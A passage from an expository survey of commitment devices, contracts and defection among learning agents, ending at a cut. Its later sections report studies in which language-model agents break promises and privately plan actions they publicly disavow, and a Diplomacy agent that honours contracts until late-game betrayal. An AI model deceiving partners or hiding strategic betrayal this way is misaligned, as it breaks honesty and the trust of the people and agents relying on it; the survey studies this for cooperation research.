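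A payment from player 1 could make B worthwhile for both players, but player 1 has little reason to pay more than necessary. Once player 2 expects player 1 to choose B, it will also choose B as long as its payoff is at least −2. Player 1 therefore needs to pay only 1, which leaves player 2 worse off than in the original equilibrium.

Geffner and colleagues first consider a rollback, in which players see every promise and any one player can cancel them all. Player 1 can then promise to pay 6 if both choose B, which gives payoffs of 4 and 3. If it promises less, player 2 cancels, and both go back to A and get 0. But Geffner and colleagues consider this power unrealistic because it would let a player annul another's binding contract.

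### Paying in small steps

Their alternative is to limit how much players can promise at once. In each round, every player may add promises to pay another player or to destroy some of its own reward, up to a fixed cap. All the promises become public, and another round follows only if every player agrees. If anyone refuses, the promises made so far remain binding and the players act under them.

With a cap of 1, player 1 in the last example adds 1 to its promise in each of six rounds. This moves the payoffs when both choose B from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3. If player 1 skips a payment or either player tries a different promise, both players end the negotiations, choose A and each get 0. The cap keeps this threat credible because neither player can change the payoffs enough in one round to stop mutual A from being an equilibrium.

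Geffner and colleagues prove that this procedure can support any division of the highest total payoff that makes every player strictly better off than in a given equilibrium of the original game. The result excludes certain degenerate equilibria in which a tiny promise could destroy the players' ability to punish a deviation. The logic resembles Ishii's ladder of restrictions, in which players gave up actions one step at a time so that neither became vulnerable too soon.

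Unlike the theorem for formal contracting, this one proves only that a good equilibrium exists, not that every equilibrium is good. Players may also disagree about how to divide the gains, since each prefers a larger share. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as an equal split, and point out that any player can limit the damage from a bad start by stopping after the first round. They did not test whether learning agents would discover the sequence of promises on their own.

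*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) shows that the order of promises also matters when one player advises another. Suppose, for example, that a shopkeeper knows which products are defective, and half of them are. The shopkeeper earns 2 from any sale, while the customer gains 3 from a sound product and loses 4 on a defective one. The shopkeeper would recommend every product, so the advice is useless, and the customer expects to lose 0.5 by buying. If the shopkeeper commits to refund 5 for a defective product, they lose 3 by selling one. They then recommend only sound products, and the customer can trust the advice.

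When both sides can make promises, the result depends on who goes first:

- If they commit simultaneously, total welfare can fall below that of every equilibrium of the original game.
- If the adviser commits first, welfare never falls below what the pair would get from the best single action taken regardless of the advice. But an efficient equilibrium may not exist.
- If the person receiving the advice commits first, an efficient equilibrium always exists. But the worst equilibrium can be worse than without promises.

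These results assume that someone can verify the facts afterwards to determine whether a refund is due. The model also sets no limit on what a player can promise. Promises like player 1's 20 in the game of Chicken would be less effective if the other player doubted that player 1 could pay.

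## Whether an agreement can reach past actions

Masks and payments both work by changing a choice that a party still has to make. Suppose the parties sign an agreement at time $t$ that also covers an earlier step $k$, where party $i$ took action $a_k$. Neither a mask nor a payment can change $a_k$, so the party has already met the restriction if $a_k$ is in $R_i(s_k)$ and can no longer meet it otherwise. Backdating a restriction therefore has no more effect than starting it at $t$.

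*JustAct* (2025), a framework for auditing software agents that belong to different organisations, works the same way. Its agents change their shared agreements to restrict which future actions the system will permit.

Consent looks forward too. A party's total return from the start of the game is

$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k r_i(s_k, \mathbf{a}_k) + \gamma^t V_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the return it still expects at time $t$. The sum is the same whether the party signs or refuses, so only $V_i$ affects its decision. A party can therefore refuse an agreement that it would have accepted a step earlier, even though the terms are identical.

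### A two-step exchange

Agent A can give up 1 so that agent B gains 3. B sees what A did and can then give up 1 so that A gains 3. The table shows their totals, with A's first.

| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

B always gets 1 more by keeping. A can work this out, so it keeps too, and both get 0. Dafoe and colleagues point to the same difficulty in ordinary trade, where a buyer may fail to pay or a seller may deliver faulty goods.

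Suppose that before A moves, the agents can sign an agreement that makes it impossible for either of them to keep. Both sign, because each gets 2 instead of 0. If B's gift arrives one step after A's, discounting reduces A's return to $-1 + 3\gamma$, and A still signs if $\gamma > 1/3$.

Now suppose A gives first and offers the same agreement afterwards. A has already done its part, so the terms restrict only B. Signing would lower B's payoff from 3 to 2, so B refuses, and A is left with −1. If A had kept, the agreement would not help either, because A could no longer do its part and B would end with −1 by giving.

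The agreement also has to last long enough to cover both gifts. In the Markov commitment game of Zhu and colleagues, each agreement lasts only one step. In this exchange, A could commit to giving at the first step, but B could not commit in advance to giving at the second. B would refuse when the second step came, so A should refuse at the first.

### The hold-up problem

A can still get a late agreement if it can pay B to sign. B needs at least 1 to cover the cost of its gift, and A will pay up to 3 to receive it. If A pays $x$, A ends with $2 - x$ and B with $2 + x$. An even split of the remaining gain means $x = 2$, which leaves A with 0, the same as if it had never given. If B can demand more than 2, A loses by going first. An agent that expects such bargaining will keep, and the exchange won't happen.

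Economists call this the hold-up problem. The classic primary source, *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978), credits the name to Victor Goldberg's 1976 work on government regulation. In its main example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the investment and $1,500 in running costs. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer there would pay at most $3,500. The publisher can then cut its offer to just above $3,500, and the owner still does better to accept than to switch.

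Without a second customer, the owner is even more exposed. The press would be worth only $1,000 a day elsewhere, so the owner would accept anything above $2,500. The owner can also hold up the publisher, for example by claiming that the press has broken down when the publisher can't get another press at short notice.

Klein and colleagues argue that the danger wastes resources even if nobody carries out a threat. Firms invest less in specialised equipment and pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise need. A long-term contract can prevent this, but the parties cannot list every contingency, and going to court is slow and expensive. Alternatively, one firm can own both sides. They note, for example, that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who are in less of a hurry and can use printers almost anywhere, generally do not.

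Both remedies apply to learning agents. The long-term contract is an agreement that the agents sign before A gives. Common ownership corresponds to training both agents on their total reward, so that B weighs its loss of 1 against A's gain of 3. Agents with different owners can use only the contract.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) reports perhaps the closest experiment, using language-model agents. Two copies of the same model each try to cross a four-by-four board, giving up a chip of the matching colour for every square they enter. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips. In one version of the game, players promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces the promises. Averaged over six models, players failed to supply 32% of the chips that came due,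 with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Some of those players had run out of the right chips, so the figures overstate deliberate defection. Adding a contract that transferred chips automatically raised the average joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Wyse and colleagues had the players negotiate every contract before the first move, and the models did not learn during play. The experiment shows that relying on a later favour is risky, but it did not test what happens when one side asks for a contract after handing over its chips.

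No experiment appears to offer learning agents the same agreement before and after one of them has performed. The prediction that B refuses the late offer is based only on the payoffs and assumes that B cares about nothing else.

### Terms that refer to the past

Agreements often refer to earlier events without changing them. Before either agent moves, A and B could agree that B must give if A has given. On B's turn, the device applies the mask only if A gave. A's action is in the past by then, but it was still in the future when the agents signed. Such a term works like a conditional commitment, except that it depends on another agent's action rather than its commitment.

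For an agreement to cover past actions, the device needs a record of them. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) points out that punishing an agent for an action requires a policy that remembers the action. In the exchange, one extra bit in the state is enough for this record.

Memory can also make payments cheaper. In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) studied a principal who pays an agent to act on its behalf and sees which states the agent reaches but not its actions. They proved that payments based on the whole history can earn the principal more than any payments based only on the current state and time step, because those cannot depend on how the agent reached that state.

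Suppose a company pays a courier to carry a parcel to a depot and then deliver it. The company can see which route the courier takes to the depot, and the route it prefers costs the courier an extra 0.5. After the depot, taking care costs the courier 1 and guarantees delivery. Without care, the parcel arrives half the time. The company cannot see whether the courier takes care, so it pays a fee only if the parcel arrives. The fee must be at least 2 to make care worthwhile, because at 2 a careful courier earns 2 − 1 = 1 and a careless one expects to earn half of 2, which is also 1.

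If the fee depends only on the final stretch, the courier earns 1 whichever route it took to get there, and the company has to pay another 0.5 for the preferred route. If the company instead cancels the fee after a wrong turn, the courier would lose 1 to save 0.5, so it takes the preferred route for no extra pay.

The company must commit to this threat before the courier sets out. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to the company and the fee is 2. If the courier arrives by the wrong route, restoring the fee gives the company 10 − 2 = 8, while cancelling it leaves an expected 5. A company free to decide at the depot would therefore pay, and a courier who knew that would ignore the threat. Bollini and colleagues note that earlier models ruled out such threats by requiring the principal's contract to be optimal at every state and step.

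A full history soon becomes too long to store, but they showed that one number can stand in for it. This number, the promise $\iota$, is the utility that the agent can still expect by following the principal's recommendations. To keep the promise, the principal chooses payments so that

$$\iota = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{payment} - \text{cost} + \iota'\right],$$

where $\iota'$ is the promise at the next step. In the example, the courier reaches the depot with a promise of 1 after the preferred route. The company needs to remember only this figure and the current state. The method finds a nearly optimal set of history-dependent payments in polynomial time, whereas finding nearly optimal payments that ignore history is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected.

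Compensating an agent for an earlier act requires a new payment. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the conference version of the formal contracting work, describes contracts that can include a transfer when the parties sign. Agent A could use such a transfer to recover the cost of an old gift to agent B if B now wanted A's help with a new project. If the project were worth 4 to B, B would accept a demand for 1. A would ask for the money because of the old gift, but B would pay it to gain from the new project.

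An amnesty waives a penalty that the device could still impose, which can bring an agent back into cooperation. If joining a new agreement is worth 2 to an agent, but joining would also mean paying an outstanding fine of 5, the agent stays away unless the others waive at least 3 of the fine.

However, penalties deter agents less if they expect amnesties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, waiving half of all fines of 1.5 lowers the expected fine to 0.75, and defection once again has a higher payoff than cooperation. Expecting an amnesty can therefore cause new breaches, even though the amnesty itself comes too late to cause the breaches it covers.

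### Rewards that arrive afterwards

The same logic applies to rewards. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, analysed long relationships in which one side can break its word, such as a worker who can take the wage and shirk. Let $e$ be the worker's cost of effort today, $\delta$ the discount factor, $U$ the return the worker expects from tomorrow onward if it keeps working, and $U_{\text{out}}$ what it expects after being caught. The worker has no reason to shirk if

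$$e \le \delta\,(U - U_{\text{out}}).$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, an employer who promises the worker 10 more tomorrow can ask for up to 9 more today. Ray uses this effect to explain why efficient agreements tend to put the worker's rewards late in the relationship. A surprise bonus of 10 costs the employer just as much but can't raise today's effort, because the worker chose that effort without expecting the bonus.

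In the two-step exchange, if A believes that B will return the gift with probability $p$, giving is worth $3p - 1$ to A, so A gives if $p$ is above 1/3. B's later action matters to A's choice only through this belief.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learners would cooperate if they could transfer reward to each other after a game. In their two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. By the time agents could make gifts, the giver could gain nothing in return, so a selfish agent had no reason to give, and cooperators could not expect a gift. Total reward ended at the level of mutual defection, as it did when agents trained separately without gifts. When agents signed contracts before play, they reached the highest possible total with two, four and eight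 agents.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the contracts were also binding, while the gifts were voluntary. An unenforced promise of a gift, made before play, would probably have failed too. The result does show that being able to reward cooperation afterwards doesn't help if no one has a reason to do so.

A trial-and-error learner has to form its expectations from experience, so an unplanned reward can affect how it plays the next game. Suppose B returns the gift in 40% of games while it is still exploring. Giving then earns A an average of 0.2, so A learns to give. But B is also learning, and it finds that keeping saves it 1 every time. As B stops returning gifts, what A learned about giving no longer holds.

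### Relabelling stored experience

Some learning agents appear to change the past, which an agreement cannot do, because they edit their records of it. Many reinforcement learning methods keep a replay buffer, a store of past states, actions and rewards that the agent reuses in training. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) had agents relabel these records. If an agent tried to reach one place and ended up in another, training could treat the attempt as a success at reaching the second place. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the procedure as replacing the goal in a stored transition and recomputing the reward under the new goal.

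*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) extends the technique from goals to general classes of reward functions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The method relabels each attempt with an instruction that matches what the robot accomplished, so the robot can learn even when it made no progress on the original task.

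An agreement could supply the new rewards. Suppose B's buffer contains a game in which A gave and B kept, so B's reward at the second step was 0. Under a contract that takes 2 from B for keeping after a gift, the relabelled reward is −2. Giving lowers B's reward by only 1, so B can learn from the old record to give whenever this contract is in force. Relabelling changes B's future policy but not the past action or its consequences, so A gets nothing for the original game.

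For a mask, relabelling has less to work with. A record of B keeping cannot become a record of play under an agreement that forbids keeping. Records of permitted actions remain usable, but the learner must also apply the restriction to what comes next. A Q-learner would aim for

$$r_i + \gamma \max_{b \in R_i(s')} Q_i(s', b),$$

so that it does not count on a forbidden action at the following step. The learner must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that its present policy would not have taken. Proximal policy optimization, which many of the experiments on agreements used, learns from fresh games and cannot simply reuse old ones in this way.

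With several agents, relabelling can make an agent learn the wrong behaviour. In the same game, A gave, B kept, and A got −1. Under a binding agreement to give, A would have received 2. But the agreement adds no payments, so recomputing A's reward still produces −1, and A learns to avoid giving. A contract that pays A 2 when B keeps raises the relabelled reward to 1. This is still too low, because under that contract B would have given and A would have received 2.

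Andrychowicz and colleagues could swap goals safely because a goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds. From A's point of view, B is part of the environment, and an agreement changes how B responds. Even without agreements, old records mislead agents whose partners are learning. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) offers two remedies, tested on small-scale combat in the game StarCraft. One gives less weight to obsolete data, and the other gives the learner each record's approximate age.

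MOCA's agents play new games under the contracts they learn about, so MOCA needs no relabelling. Playing new games takes longer but records how the partners actually behave under those contracts. No experiment appears to have relabelled old multi-agent games with agreements that were not in force at the time, so it is unclear how much training relabelling could save.

### Acting as if one had agreed beforehand

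Some decision theorists would say that B should return the gift even though it signed nothing. On their view, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned what situation it was in. This is called updateless choice because the new information does not change which policy the agent considers best. Before A moved, B would have wanted to be an agent that returns gifts, because A might then have given, so an updateless B returns the gift now.

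The argument depends on A being able to predict B. Suppose A gives exactly when it predicts that B will reciprocate, and its predictions are right with probability $q$. If B's policy is to return gifts, B gets 2 whenever A predicts correctly, or $2q$ on average. If its policy is to keep them, it gets 3 whenever A is wrong, or $3(1-q)$ on average. Returning gifts is the better policy if $q$ is above 0.6. At $q = 0.5$, A is only guessing, and B does better to keep. A responds to a policy that B already has, much as it would respond to a signed agreement, so B's later action does not cause A's earlier one.

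One objection is that an agent has many earlier standpoints, and they can support different choices. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents gets the chance to pay 1 to give the other 3. If both always give, and each has an even chance of being selected, each expects to gain 1. Then agent 1 learns that the coin is biased and has a 90% chance of selecting it. Its expected return from the arrangement is now $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 3 = -0.6$. The toss then selects agent 1.

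Agent 1 should pay according to its first standpoint but not according to its second. Using the first means acting on odds that it knows are wrong, while using the second requires a reason to ignore the result of the toss but not the bias. The choice is especially awkward for a learning agent, because its earliest standpoint is that of an untrained network with no sensible estimates of anything.

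The other objection concerns what agents will do to secure the best standpoint. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences have an incentive to commit before others do, and before they have thought carefully. In the game of Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, a driver who visibly commits to going straight gets 2, because the other driver's best response is then to swerve. A driver who waits risks having to swerve. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they crash and get −10 each.

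Kokotajlo adds that the race is to commit before learning about the other agent's commitment, which need not mean committing earlier in time. An agent can learn about that commitment by reasoning as well as by observation, so thinking longer has a strategic disadvantage. He describes becoming updateless as similar to making many commitments at once, so an agent that does this is still taking part in the race. In his example, two AI systems each commit early to punishing unfair demands, but with slightly different definitions of fairness. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

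Agents also have a reason to wait, since better-informed commitments are usually better. Kokotajlo acknowledges this and is not certain that the problem is big, but he expects the pressure to make agents commit sooner than they otherwise should. The arguments for updateless choice and about commitment races are conceptual. There appear to be no experiments showing that reinforcement learners become updateless on their own or race to commit in this way.

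A commitment device that follows the consent rule removes some of the pressure to commit first, because neither driver can use it to lock in "straight" without the other's consent. But an agent might still commit by some other means to rejecting all but its favourite terms, and it would gain by doing so before its partners did.

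## How repeated re-evaluation leads to defection

A party that did well to sign an agreement may later do better by leaving it. Re-evaluation means recomputing, after an agreement has begun, whether to keep to it, using only the returns still to come. At step $t$, let $C_i(t)$ be the return that party $i$ expects from then on if it complies, and $D_i(t)$ the return it expects if it deviates. A self-interested party complies only if

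$$C_i(t) \ge D_i(t).$$

Rewards from before step $t$ appear on neither side, so a benefit the party has already received gives it no reason to comply. In the two-step exchange, agent B therefore gains by promising to return A's gift, but does better to break the promise once A has given.

B defects even though its goals haven't changed and it hasn't miscalculated. At the start, B's promise could persuade A to give, but once A has given, the promise gains B nothing more. A reinforcement learner behaves the same way because it learns to maximise the return still to come from each state.

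Re-evaluation can undo cooperation in three ways:

- A party breaks a promise because nothing enforces it. A mask prevents this.
- A party keeps every agreement it signs but refuses to renew one that lapses at each step. A mask doesn't help, because no agreement is in force when the party decides.
- A policy that used to comply changes during further training. The agent may never compare the two returns explicitly, but training favours whichever behaviour earns more.

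### Taking turns to yield

Zhu and colleagues studied the problem of renewal in what they call a purely conflicting game, which two agents play for 16 steps. At each step, both agents choose whether to yield or insist.

| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 insists** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Insisting is the dominant strategy, and if both insist they get 0. They do better by taking turns. An agent that yields at one step and insists at the next gets −1 + 2 = 1 every two steps, or 8 over the whole game before discounting.

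The one-step agreements that the Markov commitment game allows can't sustain this turn-taking. At step 16, the agent whose turn it is to yield would get −1 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it refuses. At step 15, the other agent knows that nobody will repay it for yielding, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. The agents never break an agreement, but they also never sign a useful one, so both get 0 throughout.

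Zhu and colleagues then let agents using their learning method, DCL, commit to multi-step plans. These agents learned to alternate and earned much more than agents using the other methods. Zhu and colleagues describe adding the longer commitments only to DCL, so the comparison is better evidence for longer commitments than for DCL itself.

A two-step agreement is enough in principle. The agent that yields first expects $-1 + 2\gamma$, so it signs if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. The agent that yields second expects $2 - \gamma$, which is always positive. After the first step, the agent that yields second would like to leave because its only remaining payoff is −1, but the agreement still binds it. When the two steps are over, neither agent owes the other anything, and both have the same reason to sign again.

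A longer agreement can be worse if it stops at the wrong point. Over three steps, the agent that yields first also yields last, and its return is

$$-1 + 2\gamma - \gamma^2 = -(1-\gamma)^2.$$

This is negative for any $\gamma$ below 1, so the agent refuses. An agreement has to cover what each party owes and also give each party enough in return before it ends.

### When repetition is enough

Agents that expect to meet again may keep their word without a commitment device. Suppose two agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect for ever. An agent that cooperates gets −1 at every step, while one that defects gets 0 once and −2 afterwards. Cooperation is the better choice if

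$$\frac{-1}{1-\gamma} \ge 0 + \frac{-2\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which simplifies to $\gamma \ge 1/2$. The defector gains 1 now and loses 1 at every later step, so it must care enough about those later steps. The threat is credible because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, and neither agent gains by cooperating alone once it has begun. Above this threshold, cooperation is a self-enforcing agreement.

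Shorter retaliation raises the threshold. Two rounds of mutual defection deter a breach only if $\gamma + \gamma^2 \ge 1$, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.62. One round is never enough when $\gamma$ is below 1. Slow detection also raises the threshold. If an agent can defect for $m$ rounds before the other notices, the condition becomes $\gamma^m \ge 1/2$, so a delay of five rounds requires a discount factor of at least about 0.87.

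The agents must also not know in advance which round is last, or cooperation unravels backward from that round, as turn-taking did over 16 steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ can represent this uncertainty as the probability that the game continues after each round. At $\gamma = 1/2$, the game lasts two rounds on average.

Without a known end, agents could also take turns in Zhu and colleagues' game with no agreement at all. An agent about to yield expects

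$$\frac{-1 + 2\gamma}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

from continuing to alternate, and 0 if a refusal ends the arrangement. It therefore yields whenever $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents would need to remember whose turn it is and whether anyone has refused.

Learners can still defect when the condition is met, because permanent defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Foerster and colleagues trained independent learners with $\gamma = 0.96$, far above the threshold, and the learners ended up close to permanent defection.

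### Agreements that improve with time

Since past benefits don't motivate a party, a self-enforcing agreement must always leave it something to gain by keeping to it. Ray worked out what this implies for the whole course of a relationship. In his model, a principal, such as an employer, must honour the current step's terms but can decline to continue at the next. The agent, such as a worker, can break its word at any step.

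Ray considers agreements that are efficient, meaning that no other self-enforcing agreement would make one side better off without hurting the other. He assumes that the agent's temptation to break the agreement limits what the two sides can achieve. He proves that after a finite number of steps, every such agreement settles into the continuation that is best for the agent. Early bargaining power affects only how long the relationship takes to reach that continuation.

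A small example of his employment model shows the pattern. Each hour of work produces 1, and $h$ hours cost the worker $h^2/2$ in effort. The discount factor is 0.4, the wage must at least cover the effort, and a worker who takes the wage and shirks gets nothing at later steps. The employer's best self-enforcing agreement is then as follows.

| Step | Hours | Cost of effort | Wage | Employer's profit |
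|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 3 and after | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0 |

The worker gains nothing in the first two steps but stays because of what comes later. At step 2, for example, the worker could save 0.32 by shirking. From step 3 onward the job is worth 0.80 to the worker, and 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32, which is just enough to prevent shirking.

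The employer can re-evaluate too. By step 3 it expects no further profit, whereas a new worker on the same terms would be worth 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.57. If replacing the worker costs nothing, the employer will do so, and a worker who foresees this won't make the early effort. Ray acknowledges the problem. With free replacement, efficient agreements must offer the same terms at every step. Rising rewards become possible again if finding or training a replacement is expensive, or if future workers can see how the employer treated earlier ones.

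Ray also considers the case where the two sides bargain afresh in every period with the same relative power. The terms then can't improve for the worker over time, because the employer would use its power to undo the promised improvement. So a promise of better terms later works only if the two sides can't keep re-evaluating and reopening it.

### Breaking contracts in Diplomacy

The most detailed experiment on breach by learned agents uses the board game Diplomacy. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and each tries to control the majority of its supply centres. After a round of negotiation, all players move at the same time. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example of why players need each other. If a Red unit and a Blue unit of equal strength both try to enter Paris, neither succeeds, but Red gets in if a second unit supports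 it.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents that had learned to play without communication, first by imitating human games and then through reinforcement learning. They froze these policies and added algorithms for negotiating contracts. A contract limits each of two players to a subset of moves on the next turn, and a mask on the policy enforces that limit.

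Under Mutual Proposal, one of the two negotiation protocols, each pair of agents could agree only to a peace contract, which barred them from attacking each other's provinces or helping anyone else to do so. The contract took effect if both agents proposed it. Each agent decided whether to propose it by simulating the next turn with and without the contract and comparing its estimated chances of winning.

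Under Propose-Choose, a contract fixed every unit's move for both players. Each player could offer one contract to each of the others, then choose one of those it had made or received. Two players had a deal only if they chose the same contract. A turn has between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal actions, so the agents sampled promising moves and looked for the contract with the largest product of the two players' gains in win probability. A contract that raises both players' chances by 3 percentage points (a product of 9) beats one that raises them by 6 and 1 (a product of 6). A lopsided offer would also be harder to get accepted.

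With binding contracts, negotiating agents won up to 1.56 times as often as silent ones under Mutual Proposal and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. Kramár and colleagues then removed enforcement and introduced two kinds of deviator. A Simple Deviator signed contracts and ignored them. A Conditional Deviator assumed that its partner would keep the contract, simulated its own possible moves, including those the contract forbade, and chose the move with the highest estimated value.

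The Conditional Deviator performs re-evaluation almost exactly as defined above, and it won two to three times as often as agents that kept their contracts. But its estimates came from agents trained without contracts, so they didn't include the harm of losing a partner's trust. This didn't matter as long as the other agents didn't react to breaches.

Kramár and colleagues next gave the other agents two ways to react. Binary Negotiators refused all further dealings with a player that had broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents went further and chose moves to maximise

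$$V_i - \alpha V_j,$$

where $V_i$ is the agent's own chance of winning, $V_j$ is the deviator's, and $\alpha$ was 1. Refusing to deal greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctions were stronger, and when most players used them, deviators won much less often than the agents they had betrayed.

The Learned Deviator kept its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach was above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below another. Kramár and colleagues tuned both thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, running more than 40,000 games for each setting.

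| Learned Deviator's best setting | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in win rate over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of deviation | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a deviation | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Win rate in games with a deviation | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The deviator behaved honestly for most of the game and betrayed its partners near the end, when they had little time left to retaliate. A high rate of kept contracts can therefore hide the breaches that matter most. The win rate of about 53%, compared with the one in seven expected among equal players, doesn't prove that betrayal was so effective, because the agent betrayed its partners when it was already strong. The small overall advantage is more informative. But the deviator could learn only two numbers, and one that could retrain its whole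 policy might find better opportunities.

### Compliance under further training

Sanctions work only if agents keep applying them. A Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its chance of winning to hurt the deviator, and it gains only if the threat deters others. An agent that re-evaluates after a breach therefore has an incentive to drop the punishment. Kramár and colleagues examined whether their Sanctioning Agents would gain by breaking contracts themselves or by ceasing to punish, and found that the population was close to an equilibrium but not at one. They warn that learning agents might gradually become less cooperative, and suggest repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system as further support.

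Training could weaken sanctions even if no agent breaks a contract. Without breaches, the agents never use the part of their policy that punishes them, so no reward reinforces it, and updates to shared weights may change it by accident. Deviation could then become profitable again. The Diplomacy experiment used frozen policies, so it identifies the incentive for this decline but doesn't show the decline happening. The clearest evidence of decline comes from the language models that Piche and colleagues trained into mutual defection, though those agents had no agreement to keep.

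### Broken promises by language models

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often nine language models broke promises in six one-shot games they had not been trained on. Each model saw every player's public promise, including its own, and then chose its action in private. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios.

That figure probably overstates bad faith, because the researchers assigned the promises to the models and some breaches helped the other players. A second model judged that most of the reasoning behind the breaches didn't acknowledge breaking a promise. The models seem to have calculated the best action from the payoffs without giving the promise any weight, much as the theory of re-evaluation predicts.

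Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, they wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted. After seeing the results, they rated how much they trusted one another. The rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
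|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Where breaches were most common, more than 90% of them already appeared in the private plan, so these agents never meant to do what they announced, rather than reconsidering later. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or everyone loses. Only 4.5% of its breaches were planned, and the breach rate rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. This looks more like re-evaluation, with agents withdrawing their offers once they saw that others might volunteer.

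Repetition often made agents more honest. In the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive meal, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second. The rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds.

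Keeping an announcement is different from cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, close to the 3.00 available when everyone orders the cheap meal. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many announcements, but they all ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00.

An agent can also fail to keep a promise without changing its mind. *Empty Commitments* (2026) asks whether an agent that promises to act later will still be running when the time comes. Penalties can't prevent failures that happen because the agent has stopped running, but a program that carries out the promise automatically could.

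### Paying to leave

A party sometimes has a good reason to leave an agreement, although everything so far counts against letting it reconsider. Suppose a courier agrees to deliver a parcel for 10. The job normally costs the courier 6 and is worth 14 to the customer, so each gains 4. With probability 1/4, the van breaks down and the cost rises to 30. The courier's expected cost is then 12, so it would refuse a fully binding contract at 10. A price of 13 would leave each side an expected gain of only 1, because the contract forces delivery even when it costs 30 and is worth 14.

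The parties could add a clause about breakdowns. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, identify three difficulties with such clauses. The parties may not foresee every relevant event, the possible combinations of events multiply quickly, and a party may lie about an event that only it observes.

Their alternative is a leveled commitment contract, which lets either party leave at any time by paying the other an agreed price. If the price in the example is 4, the courier delivers when the van works and pays to leave when it breaks down. Its expected gain is

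$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 4 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 = 2,$$

while the customer gains 4 in either case. Both do better than they would at 13 with no exit.

A fine is meant to prevent breach, whereas an exit price should let a party leave when leaving is worth more than staying. A price of 4 does this because it equals what the customer loses. The courier then leaves only if the delivery would cost more than the 14 it is worth. At a price of 1, the courier would leave whenever the cost rose above 11, and some worthwhile deliveries would not happen. At 25, it would deliver even after a breakdown. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exit price has to be above 1, just as a fine does.

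When both parties want to leave, a priced exit also gives each an incentive to wait for the other to go first and pay. Suppose that performing the contract would cost each party 4, the exit price is 3, and the payments cancel if both leave at once. In one equilibrium, each leaves with probability 1/4, so there is a 56% chance that they carry out a contract neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser prove that leveled commitment can nevertheless raise both parties' expected payoffs and allow deals that full commitment would rule out. In their model, the two parties know the probabilities of each other's outside offers, which most learning agents would not know.

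An exit price can also help agents search, because an agent can accept a contract on a rough estimate of its value, calculate more carefully afterwards and pay to leave if the estimate was wrong. This matters for learners, whose early estimates are poor. But the courier's exit price wouldn't work in the turn-taking game if it were below 1, because the agent that had just received 2 would pay it and leave.

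### Renegotiation

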